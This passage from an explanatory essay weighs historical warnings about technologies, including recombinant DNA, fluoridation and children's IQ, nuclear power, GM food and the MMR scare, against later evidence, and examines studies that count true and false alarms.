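The scientists' reputations would not have helped anyone tell the two warnings apart. Both groups were respected and wrote in leading journals, and the biologists looked especially credible because they were asking to suspend their own work. Neither group could point to a victim, and both described harm that would be hard to reverse, since CFCs last for decades and bacteria multiply.

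The chemists had measurements for most steps of their argument. They knew how much CFC the industry produced, how much was in the air, which wavelengths broke the molecules apart, and how fast chlorine reacted with ozone in the laboratory. The biologists had no comparable figures. For a viral gene to cause cancer in the public, the bacteria had to escape, survive in someone's gut, deliver the gene to human cells and make those cells cancerous. If each step had a one in a hundred chance of following the last, the whole sequence would have a chance of one in 100 million. Nobody in 1974 knew the real probabilities, but a warning that depends on a series of unmeasured steps deserves less confidence than one whose steps have mostly been measured.

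The two technologies also differed in exposure. Factories were making about 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year, and nearly all of it would eventually escape. Recombinant bacteria existed in small flasks in a few laboratories, so a pause could prevent almost all exposure while researchers studied the danger.

Some evidence about tumour viruses was already reassuring. Between 1955 and 1963, millions of Americans had received polio vaccine contaminated with live SV40, and early studies found no rise in cancer. Those studies were too short to rule one out, as the long delay in asbestos cancers shows. Still, injecting people with the whole virus exposed them to it much more directly than gut bacteria carrying its DNA would. Gut bacteria had also encountered DNA from food and dead cells for millions of years, so combinations of bacterial and animal DNA might not be entirely new.

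A careful reader in 1974 could therefore have judged that CFCs would probably damage the ozone layer, and that an epidemic from recombinant bacteria was unlikely but too serious to dismiss without tests. Much more confidence would have been a mistake. The warning about supersonic airliners had also relied on measured chemical reactions, but by the late 1970s revised calculations suggested that their exhaust would do little damage and might add some ozone.

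### Did the precautions make the bacteria safe?

If a warning leads people to take precautions and no harm follows, the warning may have been false or the precautions may have worked. For ordinary gene cloning, the record after the rules were relaxed is strong evidence that the warning was false. From the early 1980s, thousands of laboratories did this work with little more than standard hygiene, and companies grew recombinant bacteria in large tanks to make insulin. Over the following decades, this work caused no known epidemic or cluster of cancers, and strict containment cannot explain that record because it was no longer in use.

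However, the weakened K-12 strain remained a real safeguard. Biologists had used it for decades before 1974 because it was convenient, so its safety was mostly luck. The polyoma experiments show that this strain is very safe when it carries foreign DNA, but they provide much less evidence about the safety of a vigorous gut bacterium carrying a toxin gene.

The 1974 letter contained two warnings with different outcomes. The fear that cloning viral or animal DNA in laboratory bacteria would spread disease was a false alarm. The concern about giving microbes the ability to make toxins or resist useful drugs was well founded, though it was never tested in the same way because laboratories kept special restrictions on such work. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that adding one mouse gene to mousepox virus had produced a strain that killed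 even some vaccinated animals. Their experiment used a virus rather than bacteria, but it showed that genetic engineering can accidentally make a microbe deadlier.

The pause was a sensible response to both concerns. LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee and wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, estimates that Asilomar and the committee together delayed research by two or three years at most. He thinks the bigger mistake was that the 1976 rules included no clear procedure for revising them as evidence came in. By 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the first alarm and organise Asilomar, was complaining that the rules were being relaxed too slowly.

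## Fluoridated water, nuclear power and genetically modified food

Most opposition to laboratory work with recombinant DNA ended within a decade. Opposition to fluoridated water, nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food has lasted thirty to eighty years, although most experts consider it mistaken or exaggerated. The evidence still supports the experts' view that GM food is safe to eat and that nuclear power is safer than coal. Their position on fluoride is weaker than it was in 2000, because of evidence that the original opponents did not have.

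### The first objections to fluoride

In the 1930s researchers noticed that people whose water naturally contained fluoride often had discoloured teeth but few cavities. About one milligram per litre seemed to protect teeth with little discolouration. In 1945 the US Public Health Service began adding that amount to the water of a few cities, to compare their cavity rates with those of other cities over ten years. Mazur (2001) recounts in *Looking Back at Fluoridation* that enthusiastic dentists in Wisconsin pressed for immediate action. In 1950, halfway through the experiment, the service recommended fluoridation for the whole country.

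Conservative groups in Wisconsin objected to fluoridation almost at once. They said fluoride was a rat poison, and that putting it in the water was mass medication and a step towards socialism. Some campaigners claimed it would make people docile. When American towns held referendums, fluoridation usually lost. Psychologists of the time said opponents had an "anti-scientific attitude". In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the mad general thinks fluoridation is a communist plot.

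But the opponents also included respectable scientists and doctors who worried about slow poisoning. Mazur calls the early promotion of fluoridation "reckless". The safety evidence consisted of rough comparisons of vital statistics between towns, plus examinations of children in one city who had drunk the treated water for three or four years. In *Debating water fluoridation before Dr. Strangelove*, Carstairs (2015) argues that some early concerns about toxicity were put aside because reassuring results accumulated and because people with little scientific standing took over the opposition. The second was a bad reason, since the opponents' lack of scientific standing didn't show that the water was safe.

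Later research mostly supported the officials. By 1993 more than 50 studies had looked for a link between fluoride in water and cancer, and a National Research Council panel found no credible evidence of one. The best-known study that reported a link compared American cities without properly allowing for age, so a fluoridated city with many old people would look dangerous. Results on hip fractures were inconsistent. The opponents were right about stained teeth. Cochrane's *Does adding fluoride to water supplies prevent tooth decay?*, a review by an international network that assesses medical evidence, estimates that about 40% of people may have some marking at 0.7 milligrams per litre, the level Americans now use, and about 12% may have enough to bother them.

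The "mass medication" objection is moral rather than a warning of harm, and it has lasted unchanged. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called fluoridation "forced medication" when he signed a ban in 2025 (WLRN, *Gov. Ron DeSantis signs measure banning fluoride in Florida tap water*, 2025).

Mazur observes that the 1950s campaigns against fluoride and against fallout from nuclear tests came from opposite ends of politics but made almost the same arguments. Both objected to exposing whole populations, without consent, to low doses of something dangerous at high doses. They also accused distant officials of ignoring the evidence, and worried most about cancer. Rachel Carson's case against pesticides had the same elements, and she was right about the harm to birds, so a reader could not have used these elements to tell a sound warning from a weak one.

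### A smaller benefit

The case for fluoridation has weakened because the benefit has shrunk, not because of harm. Early studies found 50–70% fewer cavities where towns added fluoride. Studies in the 1980s found reductions of only 8–37% among adolescents, because by then people everywhere were getting fluoride from toothpaste, drinks and processed food. Cochrane pooled two studies done since 1975, covering 2,908 children, and estimated that fluoridation prevents decay in about a quarter of a baby tooth per child. The results are compatible with anything from no benefit to half a tooth.

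Stopping fluoridation may still do some damage. Calgary, in Canada, stopped in 2011. Seven or eight years later, Lindsay McLaren and colleagues found decay in the baby teeth of about 65% of its seven-year-olds, compared with 55% in Edmonton, which had continued. Two cities are weak evidence for a general rule, and Cochrane considers the evidence on stopping too weak to draw conclusions. Calgary's voters nevertheless backed fluoridation, and the city resumed it in 2025. Opponents have been more successful in Britain, where *Legal mobilization and anti-fluoridation campaigning in post-war Britain* puts the share of England's population drinking artificially fluoridated water in 2022 at 10%.

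If the benefit is only a quarter of a tooth, Bradford Hill's rule would let officials stop fluoridation on fairly weak evidence of harm.

### Fluoride and IQ

Scientists now take seriously the objection that fluoride may slightly lower children's intelligence. *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ* traces the concern to 2006, when the National Research Council concluded from a handful of studies that high natural fluoride levels in water might affect cognition. The 1950s campaigners' claim that fluoride would make citizens docile was at best a lucky guess, because they had no such studies.

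In August 2024 the National Toxicology Program, a US government body that assesses chemical hazards, published a review of fluoride it had begun in 2016. The reviewers concluded with moderate confidence that higher exposures, such as from water with more than 1.5 milligrams per litre, are associated with lower IQ in children, according to the programme's *Fluoride Exposure*. They had too little data to say whether 0.7 milligrams per litre has any effect. Most of the evidence came from outside the United States, including China, India and Mexico, and the review covered fluoride from all sources, not just water. The programme notes that an association does not prove cause. An earlier draft called fluoride a "presumed" hazard to the developing brain, but the programme dropped that label after the National Academies found the argument for it unconvincing, according to *Fluoride and Neurodevelopmental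 Hazard Modelling*.

A month after the review appeared, a federal judge in California, Edward Chen, ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per litre posed an unreasonable risk and ordered the EPA to respond. ADA News' *ADA calls for EPA to appeal on fluoride* quotes him on "the seriousness of reduced IQ". Regulators usually want people's exposure to be at least ten times lower than a level known to do harm, and Americans' margin is much smaller, which was a reasonable argument for caution. Chen also relied on an estimate that 0.28 milligrams per litre in a pregnant woman's urine could lower her child's IQ by one point. But in a Canadian study that found lower IQ in the sons of women with more fluoride in their urine, even the women in cities without fluoridation averaged about 0.4 milligrams per litre. If the estimate is right, ending fluoridation would remove only part of the problem.

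On 21 May 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the ruling (*Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026). Chen had held the case open for the toxicology review, which both sides had agreed not to use, and then held a second trial. The appeals judges said he had taken the case over from the parties, and told him to decide it again on the evidence from the first trial. They did not rule on the science, which the government's lawyers had not challenged at the March hearing, according to *EPA's bid to toss fluoride ruling faces judges' skepticism* (Borst, 2026). Campaigners are therefore wrong to cite either the first ruling or its reversal as proof that fluoridated water is harmful or safe.

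The best recent American evidence is only partly reassuring. In *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course*, Warren, Rumore and colleagues (2026) followed 10,317 people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957, comparing those who never had fluoridated water with those who had it from birth, from age 8 or from age 14. After they allowed for family and school background, only two of 45 estimates differed clearly from zero, about as many as chance would produce. But the main worry is harm to fetuses and infants, which only the group exposed from birth can test. The researchers placed people in that group if at least one untreated well in their county had enough natural fluoride. Some of them must have drunk water from other sources, which would make any real effect harder to detect. Among teams that measured fluoride in pregnant women directly, researchers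 in Canada reported a loss of IQ in the children, but Danish and Spanish teams did not find one.

Utah banned fluoridation from May 2025 and Florida from July, while Connecticut wrote a fluoride level of 0.7 milligrams per litre into state law. When CareQuest (2026), a dental charity that supports fluoridation, mapped state policies in August 2026, it named only Utah and Florida as having statewide bans, though other legislatures were considering them. Terrell (2026), writing for a magazine hostile to fluoridation, complains that dental and public health groups have weakened or killed many of these bills. The EPA is still reassessing fluoride's effects on teeth and the developing brain, and published its protocol for the review on 3 August 2026.

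The bans fit the evidence poorly. The federal limit for fluoride in drinking water is 4 milligrams per litre, far above the level at which the toxicologists found lower IQ. Perhaps two million Americans have water with 1.5 milligrams per litre or more, and nearly all of that fluoride comes from natural sources. Utah's law only forbids adding fluoride, so it does nothing for a family whose well already contains three times as much as a fluoridated supply.

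In 1950, opponents of fluoridation could point out that fluoride was a known poison and that very little safety testing had been done, but the only sign of injury at the dose people would drink was marks on teeth. The concern about IQ has stronger evidence, because studies have measured differences in children at exposures only about twice the American level. A small loss of IQ is also the kind of harm that doctors missed with lead. However, results are still inconsistent at the disputed dose of 0.7 milligrams per litre.

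### Nuclear accidents

Opponents of nuclear power warned that reactor accidents could kill huge numbers of people, that nobody knew what to do with the waste, and that the electricity would cost too much. The warning about accidents frightened the public most.

Opponents of nuclear power were right that accidents would happen more often than officials expected. An American government study of 1975, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 per year of operation. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and cores had melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), at Chernobyl in Ukraine (1986) and in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan (2011). That is about one meltdown for every 3,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because Rasmussen was estimating the risk for American designs,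 but it suggests that his estimate was too low.

The opponents were much less accurate about the consequences. Three Mile Island released little radiation, and most studies have found no clear effect on health. The Chernobyl explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about 30 people within months. Thousands who had drunk contaminated milk as children later developed thyroid cancer, which doctors could usually treat. The number of other deaths can only be estimated, and the estimates differ enormously.

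High doses of radiation cause cancer at a known rate, and regulators assume that the risk falls in proportion to the dose, with no safe threshold. On that assumption, one sievert (a unit of radiation dose) adds about five percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. Over twenty years, some 570 million Europeans each received about half a thousandth of a sievert from Chernobyl, as much as people get from natural sources in ten weeks. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 14,000 cancer deaths. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues made a much more detailed calculation in 2006 and estimated 16,000 deaths by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. If very low doses are harmless, the true number is much smaller. Nobody will be able to check, because several hundred million Europeans will get cancer from other causes in the same period.

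Other estimates of deaths from Chernobyl cover different populations. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of the three most affected countries, expected up to 4,000 deaths among the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposures. A report for a Green member of the European Parliament estimated 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide. At Fukushima, radiation killed at most a few people, but officials attribute about 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to the evacuation and its hardships, many of them among the old and ill.

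These totals mean little until one divides them by the electricity produced. Nuclear plants have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours since the 1950s. Adding the 2,300 Fukushima deaths to each estimate for Chernobyl gives the following rates:

| Estimate of deaths from Chernobyl | Deaths per terawatt-hour of nuclear power |
|---|---|
| 4,000 (Chernobyl Forum) | 0.06 |
| 16,000 (Cardis and colleagues) | 0.18 |
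| 60,000 (top of the Green report's range) | 0.62 |

For coal, Hannah Ritchie of the website Our World in Data gives 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution. That number is also a statistical estimate, based on European plants from some decades ago, and modern filters remove much of the pollution. But even a tenth of that death rate would be about four times the most pessimistic figure for nuclear power in the table. The table leaves out accidents to miners and plant workers, but including them would not come close to changing the order.

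Opponents of nuclear power have a better record on waste, at least as critics of official promises. The US government promised that it would start collecting spent fuel from power companies in 1998. It still has no permanent storage site, and about 90,000 tonnes sit in pools and steel-and-concrete casks around the country. No member of the public is known to have died from this stored fuel, but no one can know whether it will harm anyone in ten thousand years.

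### What closing reactors cost

Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors after Fukushima and the last three in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to estimate how each would have run if the reactors closed in 2011 had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and estimated in a 2019 working paper that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Four years of deaths at that rate would exceed the Chernobyl Forum's estimate of the death toll from the Chernobyl accident.

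The study's main weakness is that it holds the rest of German energy policy fixed. If the decision to close reactors also won support for wind and solar power, that support offset some of the deaths, and the study didn't count this. I still doubt the offset was large in the first years, when coal plants visibly replaced working reactors.

*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how societies restrain technologies, suggests that 1,000 to 10,000 lives and $1–10 billion are lost a year across all the countries that held back on nuclear power. This is an order-of-magnitude guess, and it leaves open how many more reactors would have been built without the protests.

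In some countries, public resistance clearly stopped nuclear power. Italy, for example, gave it up after a referendum in 1987, a year after Chernobyl. The effect of resistance in the United States is harder to judge. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that safety rules, driven in large part by public outcry, made American plants ten times as expensive to build. It adds that opposition slowed learning, because builders normally improve and cut costs with practice, and these builders got little.

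The timing suggests that money mattered more than protest. Every reactor that American utilities ordered between 1974 and 1978 was later cancelled, many before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the increase in American plants' construction costs from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" items such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia had strong political support, but they took seven years longer than planned and cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. South Korea kept its costs down by building similar plants one after another.

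The two explanations overlap, since protesters won some of the rules and lawsuits that caused delays, and delays are expensive when a company is paying interest on billions of dollars. But it would be unfair to blame protesters for every death from coal that a reactor might have prevented. They were also right that nuclear electricity would be expensive, even though they added to its cost.

The evidence available in the 1970s supported opponents of nuclear power in several ways. Radiation was a proven cause of cancer, official estimates of accident risk rested on little experience, and the industry had no proven plan for its waste. But the evidence did not show that normally operating plants injured the public, and this was not due to a lack of research. Scientists had followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for decades and knew more about the effects of radiation than about those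 of almost any chemical. The opponents' largest omission was coal, which was already killing large numbers of people.

### GM food and mad cow disease

The first GM food in British supermarkets caused little fuss. In February 1996 two chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It carried a clear label, cost less than the ordinary kind and sold well. The following month the government admitted that BSE had probably infected people, after years of assuring the public that British beef was safe. That autumn American soya beans began to arrive with unlabelled GM beans mixed in.

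The same officials now told shoppers that there was no evidence of harm, and this time shoppers had neither a choice nor a lower price. In 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and damaged their immune systems. The Royal Society judged the experiment too flawed to support any conclusion, but by the end of 1999 the main British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004.

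BSE can't fully explain the opposition to GM food. More than a million Austrians signed a petition against it in 1997, four years before Austria found its first infected cow. Where BSE did contribute, the distrust was understandable, but BSE was evidence about the people giving the assurances, not about whether GM soya was safe.

### What the reviews found

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed some 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food for twenty years, with those in western Europe, where they mostly had not. Cancer, obesity, diabetes, coeliac disease and food allergies showed no pattern that GM food would explain. The comparison could miss a small effect, because the two populations differ in many ways,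 but it rules out a large one. The European Commission had reached a similar conclusion in 2010 after funding 130 research projects over 25 years.

The best-known study against GM food, published in 2012 by Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues, reported tumours in rats that had eaten GM maize. Each group had ten rats of each sex, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway, and the journal retracted the paper the next year.

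One health warning did have a sound basis, namely that a gene moved from one plant to another might carry an allergy with it. In the 1990s a seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soya to improve it as animal feed. Tests showed that blood from people allergic to Brazil nuts reacted to the new beans, and the company dropped the project before selling any. The episode shows why the National Academies committee wanted regulators to judge each new plant by its traits, rather than approve or reject genetic modification as a whole.

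That approach is gaining support in Europe. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed that most rules on GM crops should not apply to the many gene-edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced.

### The weeds and the seed companies

Opponents' predictions were more accurate on matters other than health. Many GM crops tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate, so farmers could spray whole fields and kill the weeds without harming the crop. Critics warned that weeds would become resistant. They did, and American farmers sprayed more and turned to older weedkillers. One of these, dicamba, drifted onto neighbouring land in 2017 and damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of soya. However, crops that make their own insecticide, known as Bt crops after the bacterium that supplied the gene, allowed many farmers to spray less.

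The warning that pollen from Bt maize would harm monarch butterflies was partly right about the harm but wrong about the cause. In 1999, researchers at Cornell University reported that the pollen killed monarch caterpillars in the laboratory. Field studies two years later found that caterpillars rarely encountered enough of it to hurt them. But the herbicide glyphosate was killing the milkweed the caterpillars eat, and one study estimated that the Midwest lost 58% of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010. Researchers still dispute how much this loss contributed to the monarch's decline.

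The economic objections were partly right. A few companies did come to control most of the seed trade, and patents stop farmers from saving GM seed. But the claim that farmers would gain nothing was wrong. In 2014, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average, with the largest gains in developing countries.

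Even early on, there was more reason to believe the warnings about weeds than the warnings about health. DDT had already led to resistant insects and earlier weedkillers to resistant weeds, so anyone could predict that heavy use of a single weedkiller would produce resistant weeds too. There was no comparable record of injury from moving genes between food plants, and no reason to think the method was dangerous in itself. Industry influence over research and the lack of long human trials were fair reasons to ask for better tests, but when independent researchers ran them, the feared illnesses did not appear.

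### Golden rice

Golden rice is genetically modified to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the first version in 2000, and Greenpeace campaigned against it from the start.

In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in introducing Golden Rice had cost India 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade. They assumed that farmers could have begun growing it in 2002, which was too optimistic. The first version made so little beta-carotene that a child would have had to eat implausible amounts to benefit, and a much richer version came only in 2005. Breeders then spent years on a line that yielded poorly because the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the plant's own genes. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued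 in 2016 that such problems, more than activists, had kept the rice out of the fields.

Opponents' share of the blame has grown since. The Philippines approved golden rice for cultivation in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024 after a petition by Greenpeace and a farmers' group. By then the potential gain was smaller than campaigners for the rice often suggest. Vitamin capsules were widely used, and Gretchen Stevens and colleagues estimated that vitamin A deficiency killed about 106,000 children worldwide in 2013, many of them in places where rice is not the staple food.

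Genetically modified (GM) aubergine gives better evidence of the harm that successful opposition can do. In 2010 India's environment minister blocked a variety that resists the insect which ruins much of the crop, and Indian farmers went on spraying. Bangladesh approved it three years later. When Akhter Ahmed and colleagues randomly assigned Bangladeshi villages to grow either the GM aubergine or an ordinary one, the GM growers harvested about 50% more and spent over a third less on pesticides.

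## Counts of true and false alarms

Two studies have tried to count true and false alarms instead of picking striking examples. The American sociologist Allan Mazur found that a little over half of the warnings he took from Edward Lawless's list were true. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner found that hardly any of the 88 overreactions alleged by critics were real. Neither result measures how often warnings in general prove true.

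### Mazur's 31 warnings

In the 1970s, Edward Lawless and his team looked for episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the American public. They found more than 200 and described 45 in detail. They meant the 45 to be representative but had no strict rule for choosing them. They left out unsafe working conditions, transport accidents and industrial fires.

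Mazur's 2004 book (Resources for the Future) uses 31 of these cases. He dropped those that involved no serious threat to health, such as an argument over whether an antique statue was genuine. The remaining cases include thalidomide, DDT, fluoridated water, the cranberries of 1959, mercury in tuna, nerve gas disposal and injuries on artificial turf.

Mazur judged whether a warning was true separately from whether it had been sensible at the time. To judge truth, he generally accepted the current position of bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences, even if some experts disagreed. Where the evidence was inconclusive, he relied on regulatory practice. For example, nobody had shown whether very low doses of X-rays do harm, but he counted the warning about them as valid because regulators agreed that people should avoid needless exposure. This is questionable, because a regulator's caution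 is not evidence of harm.

Mazur judged 18 of the warnings true and 13 false, then looked for features that could have distinguished them at the time. For each warning, he recorded who had given the information to the first journalist to report it. He classed the source as scientific if it was a researcher with a doctorate or medical degree who worked at a recognised institution and published in the usual way. He did not assess the quality of the science, which made it harder for his knowledge of the outcome to influence the coding.

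Mazur found that warnings from scientific sources were true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen advocates. Warnings that appeared in isolation were also more often true than those that appeared when the news was already full of other health threats. Resources for the Future points out in its review that Rachel Carson was an exception to both patterns. Mazur had expected hyped warnings, which sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to publicise, to be false more often, but they were not. The amount of coverage did not help distinguish true warnings from false ones either.

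### Working out a likelihood ratio

"True more than twice as often" compares scientific sources with other sources, so it is not a likelihood ratio, which compares true warnings with false alarms. The following split shows how to calculate that ratio. The totals of 18 and 13 are Mazur's, but the other numbers are invented to fit his finding.

| Source | True warnings | False alarms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
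| Scientific | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Other | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| All | 18 | 13 | 31 |

In this example, scientists issued 13 of the 18 true warnings (72%) and 3 of the 13 false alarms (23%). Dividing 72 by 23 gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.1. Ignoring the source, the odds that a warning from this list is true are 18 to 13. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives 13 to 3, or an 81% probability that a warning from a scientist is true. For other sources, the ratio is 28% divided by 77%, or about 0.36, which lowers the probability to 33%.

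The answer depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10% of warnings were true, a warning from the same scientific source would have about a 26% chance of being true.

Other splits fit Mazur's finding just as well. The ratio would be 2.5 if 14 of 18 scientific warnings and 4 of 13 others were true, and 4.3 if 12 of 14 and 6 of 17 were. The ratio is also uncertain because there are only 31 cases. A standard 95% confidence interval for the split in the table runs from about 1.1, which would make the sign nearly useless, to about 9.

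Mazur's method may also exaggerate the value of a scientific source as a sign that a warning is true. He relied on established scientific bodies to decide which warnings were true, and those bodies are likely to favour warnings from established scientists.

Lucy Deane's report on asbestos dust would not have made Lawless's list, because it got little publicity and concerned a danger at work. The review of the Resources for the Future book in *Choice*, a magazine for librarians, noted that no comparable study covers warnings that got little publicity and later proved true. The 58% figure is too low for warnings as a whole if many such warnings exist, but too high if newspapers also ignored a great many false alarms.

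### Eighty-eight alleged overreactions

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) asked how often governments had acted on a risk that wasn't there. They searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged cases, most of them from a few books. For each case they looked first for reviews by international panels, then for national ones, and used individual studies only if there were no reviews.

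Hansen and Tickner published the full list in 2013. Adding up its entries gives these shares:

| Category | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsettled | 32 | 36.4% | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | 31.8% | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | 12.5% | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | 8.0% | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk increased another | 6 | 6.8% | Nitrites in cured meat |
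| Regulatory false positive | 4 | 4.5% | Saccharin |

The shares of true and false alarms depend on which books the researchers read. At least 28 of the cases appear in the American Council on Science and Health's catalogue of scares, and Hansen and Tickner call six of those (21%) real risks. They call 22 of the other 60 cases (37%) real.

### The four false positives

Only two of the four false positives involved a warning about a technology; the other two were mistaken forecasts about a disease. In one of these, the US Department of Agriculture expected Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, to devastate the maize crop for a second year in 1971, and decided that farmers should plant more. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because of the weather.

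The other mistaken forecast was about swine flu in 1976. The strain resembled that of 1918, and two popular theories also pointed towards an epidemic. One was that major epidemics came every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and the other was that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years. Vaccinating everyone also looked cheap. The 1968 epidemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a financial loss, a $135 million programme would pay for itself if the chance of an epidemic was above about 7%.

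The government was wrong to press on as the evidence changed. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. The programme's scientists knew this and continued. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease struck about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme, and the government eventually paid $83 million in compensation. The adviser who had wanted to store the vaccine had given a broadly correct warning about a technology when he urged caution about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies.

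Saccharin and food irradiation are closer to the disputes over pesticides and GM food. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, but researchers later concluded that the mechanism doesn't operate in people. The United States dropped the warning label in 2000. The sweetener had stayed on sale, so the mistake did little harm.

Irradiation kills bacteria and insects in food with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. The FDA allowed it for wheat, potatoes and canned bacon in 1963. In 1968 the agency withdrew permission for bacon after a review found problems in animals fed irradiated food, such as fewer surviving offspring. It allowed no further foods until 1983. Critics feared the new chemicals that radiation creates in food. Researchers could not run the usual test, which is to feed animals an exaggerated dose, because the animals refused to eat food that had been irradiated so heavily.

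In 1981 the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that food irradiated at normal doses was safe, but when the FDA reviewed more than 400 animal studies, it found only five good enough to support safety on their own. Later reviews still agreed with the WHO, and nearly all the suspect chemicals also occur naturally in food or form during cooking.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision on bacon was reasonable in 1968, and the animal results support them. The FDA's later slowness is harder to defend. By one estimate, irradiating a tenth of American poultry could save up to $50 million a year by preventing illness. Regulation explains only part of that loss, because shoppers kept avoiding irradiated food after the FDA allowed it.

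### The MMR scare

In February 1998 the London doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel problems, most of whom also had autism. Parents or doctors remembered that the first signs had appeared soon after the MMR vaccination. The paper had no comparison group. British children usually received the vaccine early in their second year, around the age when parents start to notice autism, so in some families the first signs would appear soon after vaccination by chance.

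Large studies soon made the missing comparison. In Denmark, Kreesten Madsen and colleagues (2002) followed about 537,000 children and found that autism was no more common among those who had received the MMR vaccine. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the suggestion of a link in 2004. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, after a disciplinary panel found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly. Hansen and Tickner say the suspected cause was thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, but the MMR vaccine never contained it.

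The share of English children who received the vaccine by age two fell from about 92% to 80%. In 2012–13 doctors reported more than 1,200 cases of measles around Swansea in Wales, where many older children had missed the vaccine during the scare. Hansen and Tickner's definition suits their question about regulators, but it excludes this scare, one of the most harmful false alarms of recent decades.

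The warning would also have passed Mazur's test, because Wakefield was a doctor at a well-known teaching hospital and published in one of the world's leading medical journals. A reader who looked at the evidence instead would have seen a study of 12 children that relied on parents' memories and had no comparison group.

### Mobile phones

The American Council on Science and Health dates the alarm over mobile phones to 1993. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, most reviews had found no danger from less than ten years of use, but some small studies reported slightly more brain tumours after longer use. Pooled data from the Nordic countries and Britain showed an excess of tumours on the side of the head where people said they held the phone. That pattern could be real, or patients looking for an explanation could have misremembered which side they used. In 2011 IARC classed the radio waves from phones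 as possibly carcinogenic.

Later researchers avoided relying on people's memory by recording their phone use before they fell ill. Maria Feychting and colleagues (2024) followed more than 250,000 phone users in five European countries for about seven years. Those who had spent the most time on calls developed brain tumours no more often than the others. Ken Karipidis and colleagues (2024) reviewed 63 human studies for the WHO and concluded with moderate confidence that mobile phones do not cause brain tumours, even after ten years or more of use.

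A 2025 companion review of animal experiments found strong evidence that radio waves can cause two kinds of tumour in male rats. Much of that evidence came from an American experiment that exposed the animals' whole bodies for nine hours a day, so it reveals little about the risk from a phone held to the ear. The human studies are more relevant, and brain tumours have not become noticeably more common as phones have spread. The brain tumour warning now looks like a false alarm, although a very small risk would be hard to rule out.

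Reclassifying mobile phones would probably move them from the unsettled group to the alarms that led to no regulation. It would not add to the four false positives, because governments did not stop anyone from using a phone, though they set general limits on radio waves and some advised people to keep calls short.

### Are false positives rare?

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", and that fear of them is misplaced. But the share of false alarms in their list depends heavily on which cases are counted. It is 13% if we count only the 28 real risks and the four false positives, and 35% (15 of 43) if we also count every alarm that led to no regulation as false. If all the unsettled cases proved false too, the share would be 63% (47 of 75).

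That last figure is certainly too high, because the unsettled group includes BSE, which had killed more than 170 people in Britain by 2013. Even 35% may be too high, since the alarms without regulation include the one over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women.

But 13% is probably too low, because Hansen and Tickner accept that a risk is real more readily than that it is absent. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that they treated cautious regulatory assumptions as facts and uncertain statistical links as proven causes, and that they counted a company's contamination of its own product as evidence of a real risk.

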